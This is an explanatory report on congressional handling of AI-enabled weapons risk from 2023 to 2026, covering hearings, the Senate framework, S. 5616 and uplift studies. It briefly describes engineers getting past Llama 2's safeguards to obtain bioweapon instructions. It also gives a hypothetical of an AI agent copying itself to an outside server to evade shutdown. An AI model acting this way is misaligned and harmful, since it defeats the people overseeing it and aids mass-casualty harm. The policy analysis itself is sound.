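# How the US Congress Took Up AI Weapons Risk: Hearings, Senate Frameworks and Defense Authorization, 2023–2026

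## How Congress acts on a technology risk, and what counts as a mass-casualty weapon

Since 2023, members of the US Congress from both parties have argued that the federal government should oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models because they could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This argument, called the weapons frame here, appears in committee hearings, a Senate framework, several bills and the annual defense authorization acts. It is narrower than the general case for AI safety, which also covers harms such as discrimination, chatbots that endanger children, and systems that escape their developers' control.

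The issue attracted sponsors from both parties early. In April 2024, two Republican senators (Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas), a Democrat (Jack Reed of Rhode Island) and an independent (Angus King of Maine) proposed a framework for federal oversight of advanced models. Congress never voted on it. Readers need some vocabulary and knowledge of procedure to distinguish support for a proposal from its enactment.

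### Weapons of mass destruction in existing law

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin, poison their victims. Biological weapons spread a disease, such as anthrax, or a toxin. Radiological weapons, or "dirty bombs", scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons explode by splitting or fusing atoms. The four involve very different engineering, but governments group them because any of them could kill or injure many people at once.

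Federal criminal law has its own list of weapons of mass destruction. Section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to use one, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to do so. The maximum penalty is life in prison, or death if someone dies. The section lists four kinds: a "destructive device", which elsewhere in the code means bombs, grenades and similar weapons; a weapon meant to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals; a weapon involving a biological agent or toxin; and a weapon designed to release radiation at a dangerous level. Congress wrote the section in 1994 and has since replaced the original terms "poison gas" and "disease organism" with broader ones.

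This definition is wider than CBRN because it includes ordinary explosives. OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 2332A* lists *United States v. McVeigh* (1998) as the leading case, and Timothy McVeigh used a truck bomb in Oklahoma City. A weapon qualifies by its type, regardless of how many people it hurts. The law is narrow in another respect, because it punishes people who use or plot to use such a weapon but doesn't require the maker of a general-purpose tool to check beforehand whether the tool could help them. The AI bills address that earlier stage, before a tool has helped anyone use or plot to use a weapon.

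The statutory list does not include computer attacks, but senators grouped them with the listed weapons almost from the start. Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the release that announced the 2024 framework, lists "biological, chemical, cyber, and nuclear threats" without a separate argument for including cyber. Romney's bill that December, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, includes all four CBRN categories plus cyber.

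The sponsors may be part of the explanation. King co-chairs the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body on cyber defense, and sits on the Armed Services Committee. The first sentence of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) mentions both posts. There is also a technical reason. A model that writes good software could be used for hacking even if nobody designed it for that, so a single review before release could look for both dangers. The executive branch later went further. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

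Adding cyber makes the definition less precise. Hardly any chemical weapon is trivial, but cyberattacks range from a stolen password to a failed power grid, so a drafter has to specify which ones are serious enough to count. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July 2026, sets numerical thresholds. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the bill, helping with a CBRN or cyber weapon is one of the ways a model can contribute to that harm.

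### Frontier models, compute, uplift and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, drafters look for something they can count.

Lawmakers have mostly decided which AI models to cover by how much computation went into training them. The duties in the 2024 framework, Romney's bill and the FRONTIER Act all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an unofficial copy of the framework in a database of AI policy documents, traces the figure to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but the figure stayed in the bills.

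The 2024 Senate bill also covers data centers with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a center would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At a third of capacity, it would need about five weeks.

The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect proxy for how dangerous the model is. The Senate bill expressly mentions models designed for work in biology or chemistry, but these too must pass 10^26 operations, so it would not cover a small specialist model, even one that could help someone make a poison. The bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes at least every two years based on what models could do. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but doesn't give them the power to lower it, which could become a problem if developers learn to get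 dangerous capabilities from less computation.

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a dangerous task, compared with the tools that person already has. For example, a novice gets uplift if they fail at a laboratory procedure with a textbook and a search engine, then succeed with a chatbot's coaching. An expert who could have done the work anyway gets none. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale AI researcher describes DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test built to study how much uplift a novice can get from a language model. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, with the best reaching about 67 percent.

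Scores like these are indirect evidence because they grade the advice, not whether a novice could act on it. Much also depends on the baseline for comparison. The FRONTIER Act includes one in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that is already publicly accessible, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model of this general type.

Loss of control is a different worry. It means that an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions in ways they cannot stop, even if nobody meant any harm. For example, a software agent might copy itself to an outside server and keep working after engineers try to shut it down. The 2024 framework left this risk out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, objected in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024)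 and asked the senators to cover the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems as well as deliberate misuse. The FRONTIER Act does cover it, listing a model "evading control" of its developer or user as another route to catastrophe. A bill that uses the phrase "catastrophic risk" therefore may not be based on concern about weapons.

### From a hearing to a law

Most public activity on AI in Congress happens at stages that create no legal obligations. At a hearing, invited witnesses testify and committee members question them. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) notes that hearings are also used to draw attention to legislation, and that a bill can advance without a hearing.

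A framework or letter has no formal standing. The four senators addressed theirs to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group and asked the public for comments. AGORA's entry wrongly labels it "enacted", though it was only a proposal.

Introducing a bill is the first step that takes legal form. Any member can introduce one in his or her own chamber, and colleagues can cosponsor it to show support, both of which take little effort. Each committee receives far more bills than it can take up, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, decides which ones get attention.

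A markup is the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold one unless they expect to approve the bill, so a markup is better evidence of support than a long list of cosponsors. Still, many bills that clear committee never get a floor vote.

In the House, the majority party's leaders control the floor. The House passes most bills under "suspension of the rules", a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. For a contested bill, the leaders can set special terms that allow it to pass by simple majority.

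The Senate gives individual members far more power. It can take up or pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks this. A senator who tells the leadership in advance that he or she will object has placed a "hold" on the bill. The slower alternative is cloture, a vote to limit debate. Sixteen senators must sign the motion, and the vote comes two session days later and needs three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes. The Senate can then continue consideration for up to 30 hours before a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Leaders may have to go through this process once to bring a bill up and again to finish it, so even a bill with 60 supporters can lose out to other business.

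Having sponsors from both parties matters in practice because a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 and will hold 56 seats to the Republicans' 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat votes for an AI bill, it will need four Republican votes to reach 60.

Both chambers must then pass identical text, which the president can sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely succeeds. Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, so his position influences any bill well before it reaches his desk.

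All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. Bills that have not become law by its end expire, and their sponsors must start again. Romney introduced his bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) marks it "now defunct". Bills that get further can also expire. A predecessor of the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill on voluntary standards and testing with two Democratic and two Republican sponsors, cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but went no further. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports the bill's reintroduction in the next Congress.

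Sponsors can sometimes avoid the wait by attaching their text to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law that Congress treats as must-pass. The act for fiscal 2026 has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### Committees and agencies with a claim

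Nearly every committee holds hearings and writes bills on AI, as the lobbying firm BGR Group observed in its *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025). Five in the Senate matter most for weapons risk:

- Commerce, Science, and Transportation received Romney's bill, which would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. The committee also handles consumer questions: the American Action Forum, a think tank, lists a bill on children's access to chatbots among those before it.
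- Judiciary has charge of federal criminal law, section 2332a included.
- Armed Services writes the Senate's version of the NDAA.
- Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs has a subcommittee on emerging threats, whose September 2023 hearing Romney's bill cites in its findings.
- Energy and Natural Resources has a claim through the Energy Department's laboratories and computers.

In the House, a bill goes to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. The Senate nearly always sends a bill only to the committee that covers its main subject. Drafters therefore have some influence over which committee gets a bill, and that committee's chair has great influence over what happens next. Chairs try to protect their jurisdiction. In November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs Commerce, replied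 that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel in the House.

Knowledge of the weapons and responsibility for testing AI lie largely with different agencies. The Energy Department oversees the national laboratories and, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, the nuclear arsenal. The 2024 framework cited the department's long experience with classified data and very large computers in its favor as a possible regulator. The Department of Homeland Security works to prevent attacks inside the country and includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Defense Department protects its forces against CBRN attack and includes the National Security Agency. Romney's bill would have required most of these agencies to lend staff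 to the new Commerce office for at least a year at a time.

Commerce already has a small testing unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Developers have given NIST access to their models by agreement, and no statute requires them to. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the unit's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. AP also found that the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the unit's staff to report to it informally. A law that relied on CAISI to judge weapons risk would have to strengthen the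 unit as well as assign it the task.

As of June 2025, Congress had passed no law creating broad regulatory powers over AI, only more targeted provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In November 2026, Senator Ted Cruz still hoped that the two parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. By then the Senate had been considering AI weapons risk for three years, and Republicans and Democrats had put their names to the same proposals. What kind of support was there for treating AI as a weapons risk, and how much did that support achieve?

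## What witnesses told Congress about AI and biological weapons

A handful of expert witnesses told Congress that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. One of them, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on July 25, 2023, that within two to three years AI systems might supply all the missing knowledge for a large-scale biological attack. The later end of that range passed in July 2026, so his forecast can now be checked.

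Amodei pointed the senators to earlier testimony on the subject, given that March by Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. But Amodei ran a company that built frontier models, and he could describe tests of such models' knowledge.

### Amodei's argument

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The other two witnesses were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

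In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when they might arrive. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already present. The misuse of models that had become good at science and engineering was two to three years away, and systems that humans could not control were further off. He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risk of misuse. His focus on weapons was partly meant to prepare Congress for the long-term risks, which he considered real but too abstract to make policy for directly.

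His argument starts with the pace of progress. He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates give growth of about 5.7 to 20 times a year. That is a factor of 32 over two years at the slow rate, or 8,000 over three years at the fast rate. Neither number translates directly into skill at a particular scientific task.

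Amodei then said that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that this shortage of expertise helps keep the public safe. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied existing models for six months and found that the models could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. If models kept improving at the same pace, he saw a "substantial risk" that they would be able to fill in all of the steps in two to three years, which would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

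The senators had to take the study largely on trust. Amodei described it only in outline, gave no scores, and did not say how the models compared with a person using a search engine. He offered private briefings and said that officials who had already received one found the results "disquieting". He had good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but the forecast depended on how far the 2023 models fell short, which readers could not determine from the public record.

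The forecast also changed during the afternoon. In his written testimony, Amodei said models would pose this risk if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place. In his opening statement, as transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he used nearly the same words but dropped the condition. Later he told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely" to come in two to three years, a stronger claim than "substantial risk". Near the end he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to aim for, with some chance of 2024, and warned of "a really bad time" if no restraints were in place by then. The written version is the most careful and the fairest to test. In it, he predicts what unguarded models will be able to do, not that anyone will carry out an attack.

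Amodei made three policy requests on this basis. He said the government should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to finished models. Developers should have to pass safety tests during training and before release, with priority given to biology, cyber and radiological materials. Congress should also fund research on testing itself, preferably through NIST. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially. He argued that voluntary restraint would not be enough because bad actors could build a model themselves, steal one, or adapt one that a company had released openly.

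Bengio and Russell both wanted regulation, but mainly because of the risk of losing control over systems smarter than people. Bengio devoted most of his time to this risk, and Russell has worked on it for a decade. They mentioned biological weapons as one misuse among several and brought no separate evidence about them. They did add a comparison with nuclear weapons. In a discussion of openly released models, Bengio quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Russell compared an open release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a warning label.

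Amodei was more cautious on this point than either of them. He thought the open models released by mid-2023 carried fairly limited risks. He objected to where open releases were heading, because a company that has published its model can no longer cut off a dangerous user or change the model.

### What the senators did with the warning

Amodei had warned about people misusing AI, but Blumenthal spoke of "superhuman AI" that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own" or decide by itself to contaminate Washington's water supply. He used the danger to argue for a new agency with the power to license high-risk development, enforce rules and fund countermeasures. His most specific question about biology was whether a law should set qualifications for testers. He noted that Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts, while another company had apparently relied on graduate students. Amodei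 agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise but preferred requirements that regulators could update as they learned which tests worked.

Hawley never asked about biological weapons. He listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and first asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports had put at $300 million and at least 10 percent. On national security, he asked where companies made AI chips and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply. He then turned to poorly paid contractors in Kenya who had screened violent material for OpenAI. At the end, he asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Amodei gave the clearest version of the forecast in response, citing the testing regime and the target years.

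The other two senators who spoke raised other concerns. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fake election videos and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and about musicians whose voices AI could copy.

The senators' publicity shows the same range of interests. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, highlights large technology companies, supply chains and offshored jobs. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, begins with election security. By contrast, the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* led with the weapons claim and reported that Amodei feared such weapons "in as little as two years".

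Blumenthal closed by praising the "bipartisan unanimity" in the room. In July 2023 the two parties agreed that the federal government had to act, but not that weapons were the reason.

### The closed forums

The subject came up again seven weeks later, in a private meeting. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, had decided that ordinary committee hearings were too slow a way for senators to learn about AI (Miller, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, 2023). He instead organized a series of closed "AI Insight Forums" with Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. More than 60 senators attended the first forum on September 13, 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023).

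At that meeting Tristan Harris, co-founder of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, told senators that engineers working with him had got Llama 2, an AI model that Meta released openly, to give instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that people could already find similar instructions online, according to Search Engine Journal, which cited an account in the *Wall Street Journal*.

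Their exchange concerned the central issue, uplift. Harris's test showed that users could get past the model's safeguards, but it had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that the answers were accurate or better than a web search. Zuckerberg's reply also had a weakness, because scattered material online may be of little use to a novice until something organizes it, explains it and answers follow-up questions.

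The meeting was private, so there is no public transcript of this argument, but people who were present described it to reporters, and a senator repeated Harris's claim at an open hearing six days later. Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI attended along with Zuckerberg. Fortune (2023) reported heavy criticism of the secrecy and of the guest list, which it described as consisting only of powerful technology executives. That description is exaggerated, since Harris came from a nonprofit, and the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders* (2023) also mentions guests from defense, research, education and civil society.

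One defender of the format told Fortune that the senators who came really wanted to learn and that nobody was performing for the cameras. That may well be true, and it may have helped members of both parties speak frankly. But outside scientists couldn't examine the claims that senators heard. This mattered most for claims like Harris's, which depend heavily on how the tester set up the test. Schumer's series ended that December with sessions on "doomsday scenarios" and national security, also held in private.

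### Two experts disagree in public

A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging threats held the open hearing on September 19, 2023. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired it, and Mitt Romney was the senior Republican. The transcript, *Advanced Technology* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2023), contains that year's best public debate on whether AI adds much to the danger of biological weapons.

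Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress that the American bioweapons program of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, including more than 500 highly trained scientists, and cost $40 million over several years. Officials then regarded that as the smallest program that could work. In the 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese terrorist group, tried to make and spread biological weapons with only a handful of trained scientists. It failed, but completed many of the steps. Since then, Allen said, gene editing has become cheap enough for amateurs. This evidence concerned the falling cost of biotechnology in general. He discussed AI later, in answer to a question, pointing out that the rules on dangerous pathogens are based on lists and that AI might help someone design a pathogen not on any list.

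Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, made a bolder claim than Amodei had in July. He told the subcommittee that existing AI could already help non-state groups with biological attacks that would cause pandemics, and that more advanced systems would lower the barriers until one person could kill millions. He regarded information as the last barrier to pandemic weapons because living cells can reproduce a virus, whereas someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb must still obtain the nuclear material.

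Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagreed. He said the information barrier was "already extremely low", so a chatbot that lowered it further would change less than people feared. He wanted to put other measures first, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and managing large collections of genomic data better.

Alstott and Murdick thus disagreed about what was stopping terrorists. AI was a serious new danger if they lacked know-how, but its advice would do little if they could already find the know-how and the real obstacles were materials, equipment and practical skill. Neither had data that could settle the question. Hassan repeated the claim from the closed forum, adding that the work on Meta's model had taken $800 and a few hours, and asked Alstott whether bad actors could use AI to develop modified biological or chemical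 weapons. Alstott said there was a risk and that researchers were still working out its size. RAND was comparing teams that had AI with teams that did not, and he couldn't discuss the unfinished results. He had therefore made his statement about existing AI before RAND finished the experiment that might have supported it.

The witnesses agreed more on what to do. Alstott also wanted DNA screening and identity checks on customers who buy synthetic genes or the machines that make them. For AI developers, he wanted reporting of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips, security rules against theft, independent assessment of the largest models before training, during training and before release, and a protected channel for sharing safety problems.

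The senators addressed weapons risk much more directly than Blumenthal's subcommittee had in July. Hassan said that Congress had paid less attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI helping terrorists with unconventional weapons, than to other AI dangers. She also asked about new variants of fentanyl and about hardware that would run only safe AI. Murdick answered that nobody yet had a clear idea how to build such hardware.

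Romney said he was closer to terrified than optimistic about AI. He doubted that Congress could write detailed technical rules and wanted to know which official should be in charge. Alstott replied that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that no part of the government had clear authority to stop someone from releasing a system that would predictably get millions of people killed. He suggested giving that authority to an independent agency or to the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. Romney and three colleagues took up the same question in the framework they published the following April.

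James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, was more skeptical of official power. He pressed the witnesses to define "responsible AI" and said that bureaucratic flexibility made the hair on his neck stand up. Alstott advised him to drop the phrase "responsible AI" and name particular harms. He said the government does not certify rockets as responsible, but it does refuse launches aimed at people's houses. He added in closing that Americans hold diverse values but largely agree on national security and public safety, so those were a good place to start.

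### The House hearing of December 2025

More than two years later, on December 17, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee held a hearing solely on AI and biosecurity. By then there was far more evidence about the models. Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, presented much of it in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (2025).

She separated two dangers that earlier witnesses had often treated as one. Chatbots and similar language models could increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. Specialized biological models, trained on data such as genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, could make the worst possible attack worse by helping experts design new pathogens. She thought policymakers had neglected the specialized models. Their developers often release them without basic safety checks, and scientists have not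 agreed on which abilities are dangerous.

Pannu reported that some language models now outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical and visual knowledge as well as facts. On another test, the best models beat most human experts at tasks such as managing robotic laboratory equipment. But models still needed a lot of development before they could work as independent computational biologists. The leading companies tested their models for uplift and trained them to refuse requests connected with biological weapons, but no federal law required them to report the results.

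Her requests to Congress were narrower than Amodei's and did not include a government test that every new frontier model must pass before release. She wanted Congress to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, authority to define the small group of biological models that needed oversight, and money to track language models and automated laboratories. CAISI would review the definition at least every six months. She also asked for controls on the most sensitive biological data, updated federal rules for research on pathogens designed with AI, and a law on gene synthesis.

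Members' questions reflected their existing concerns. The Republican majority chose the excerpts in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*. In them, Dan Crenshaw of Texas asked how AI could help with defense. Russ Fulcher of Idaho asked which parts of President Trump's executive order of that May would stop threats from synthetic genes, and Pannu told him that the order called on Congress to make screening mandatory. Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee asked about early signs of misuse. Another witness, McKnight, described software that examines DNA samples for signs of genetic engineering.

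In their opening statements, the senior Democrats attacked the administration. Clarke (2025) argued that its health policies had left the country less ready than ever for a pandemic, whether natural or "created by Artificial Intelligence". Pallone (2025) discussed health insurance and accused Republicans of living in an "alternate reality". Clarke accepted that AI could contribute to a pandemic, but she and the Republicans didn't reach a joint position because they disagreed about whether the administration was making the country safer.

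House Republicans kept returning to the subject in 2026. In September, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee announced letters asking the Energy Department and two research agencies how they were promoting biotechnology while guarding against its misuse, including where biotechnology and AI overlap.

### The forecast after its date

The first controlled studies, in January 2024, favored the skeptics. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, made the kind of comparison Alstott had described to Hassan. The researchers asked teams of about three people to plan an attack, with up to seven weeks and 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

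OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Again, some had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could explain both. Because these studies tested planning and answers on paper, using models that are now very old, they are a fair check on Alstott's claim about the AI of 2023 but a poor one on a forecast for 2025 and 2026.

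A better test came in February 2026 with *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices working in a real laboratory to two groups of roughly equal size, one using the internet alone and the other using the internet and language models. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference of about one person. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the results were also consistent with no benefit.

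This trial is the skeptics' best evidence. It tested people doing physical work, with models from the start of Amodei's window, and nearly everyone failed with or without help. It supports Murdick's view that information was never the main obstacle. It also suggests that a model's high score on a virology exam is weak evidence of what a beginner can do at a laboratory bench. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it could not test the models released in 2026.

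Those who share Amodei's concern can cite later gains in the models' knowledge. In 2023 he said that the missing pieces were specialist knowledge not found in ordinary sources. By the end of 2025 some models were outscoring specialists on tests of that kind of knowledge. In June 2026 Anthropic judged in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is Amodei's company and was assessing its own product. Still, a developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous its product could be, though it may benefit from a reputation for very powerful models.

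Amodei was largely right about how the knowledge of AI models would improve and how fast. His most alarming prediction, that many more actors would gain the ability to carry out a large attack, remains unproven. Anthropic's own finding concerns groups that already have money and skills, and the one laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit. The absence of an attack would not prove him wrong, because his written forecast concerned models without guardrails, and the leading companies have added guardrails to theirs, mostly by choice. The mandatory tests he asked the Senate for in July 2023 were still not law when the three years in his forecast ended.

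## The Senate framework on extreme AI risks and the bill that followed

At a Senate hearing in September 2023, Mitt Romney asked which official should be in charge of dangerous AI systems. On April 16, 2024, he and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a letter with four options for who should have that role. Their framework would have required developers of the most advanced models to get a federal license before releasing them. By December the senators had turned the framework into a bill that kept a mandatory test for weapons risk but dropped the license requirement.

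### The April framework

The letter, which Senator Jack Reed (2024) published with the framework attached, concerns the "extreme risks" of AI being used to help develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators also mentioned disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, but left these to other legislation. A colleague could therefore support the framework without taking a position on those issues.

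The senators cited warnings from federal agencies, the 2023 hearings and a handful of studies as evidence. They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but argued that a single tool would make it accessible to non-experts. They had little data to support this argument. They cited an early report from RAND's study of AI and biological attacks, but not the final result from January 2024, which supported the skeptics.

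The framework would cover only models that passed the threshold of 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. In the release Senator Jack Reed issued the same day, the sponsors described such models as "still yet to be developed", so they did not expect the rules to affect products already on sale.

Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report big purchases or heavy use to the overseer and check who their customers were, particularly foreign ones. A developer would have to notify the overseer before starting to train a frontier model. It would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from leaks and theft. Before release, the model would go through an evaluation limited to the four risks, and the developer would need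 a license to release it.

These licenses would be tiered by risk. The developer of a low-risk model might get permission to publish it openly, so that anyone could download and alter it. The developer of a riskier model might be allowed to release it only to vetted customers, or to the public in some limited form.

The senators offered four choices for the overseer:

- A new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments that reviews foreign investment in American companies for security risks.
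- The Commerce Department, using NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.
- The Energy Department.
- An entirely new agency.

Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, criticized two of these in PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*. He said that Commerce and NIST were not set up as oversight agencies and would need new powers from Congress. He called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add another layer of approval for the military and intelligence agencies. He preferred the office at the Department of Homeland Security that already dealt with weapons of mass destruction. His point about Commerce was a weak objection to a plan for legislation, because Congress could grant the missing powers in the same law, as the December bill tried to do.

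The leaders who received the letter did not take up its plan. In May 2024, Schumer's group issued its own AI road map, which sent AI legislation back to the regular committees. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), the road map and its supporting material mentioned existential risk only once, in a note that some participants at one briefing worried about severe harm while others were more optimistic. Romney told Roll Call that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year because the Senate moved "as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

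### From a license to a review

Maggie Hassan, who had chaired the September 2023 hearing, joined as a cosponsor of the bill, S. 5616. The title changed from the "Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks" to the "Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act".

Romney's statement had also changed since April, when he warned of risks to "national security and our humanity at large". In Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, he used almost the same sentence without the reference to humanity, and said he hoped the bill would help Congress and "the incoming administration" decide what to do. Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate in the meantime. The sponsors did not explain the bill's new title, but they probably wanted to appeal to a president who would revoke Biden's AI order within weeks.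 The title describes the bill poorly. A nonbinding passage near the start supports keeping an advantage over foreign adversaries and leaving room for new companies, but most of what follows is regulation.

The bill, as the U.S. Senate printed it, defines a covered model in three clauses, and a model must satisfy all of them:

- The developer used more than 10^26 operations in total to train it.
- It is either a general-purpose model able to do many kinds of task, or one designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
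- Users in the United States can get access to it.

The middle clause broadens the framework's list of subjects, replacing bioengineering with biology and adding radioactive materials. The April list had omitted radiological weapons, even though the senators' letter cited a test in which a chatbot gave instructions for a dirty bomb. The bill adds radiological risks throughout.

The last clause brings in foreign companies that offer their models to Americans, but it is badly drafted. The bill's main safeguard is a test before release, and a literal reader could argue that the clause doesn't cover a model until it has been released, which is too late for the test. The rest of the bill makes sense only if the clause includes models that are about to be released, and a court would probably read it that way.

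The definition of a developer is also broad, and includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. A small company that adapts someone else's large model might therefore take on the same duties as the company that built it, even though the sponsors wanted to protect newcomers.

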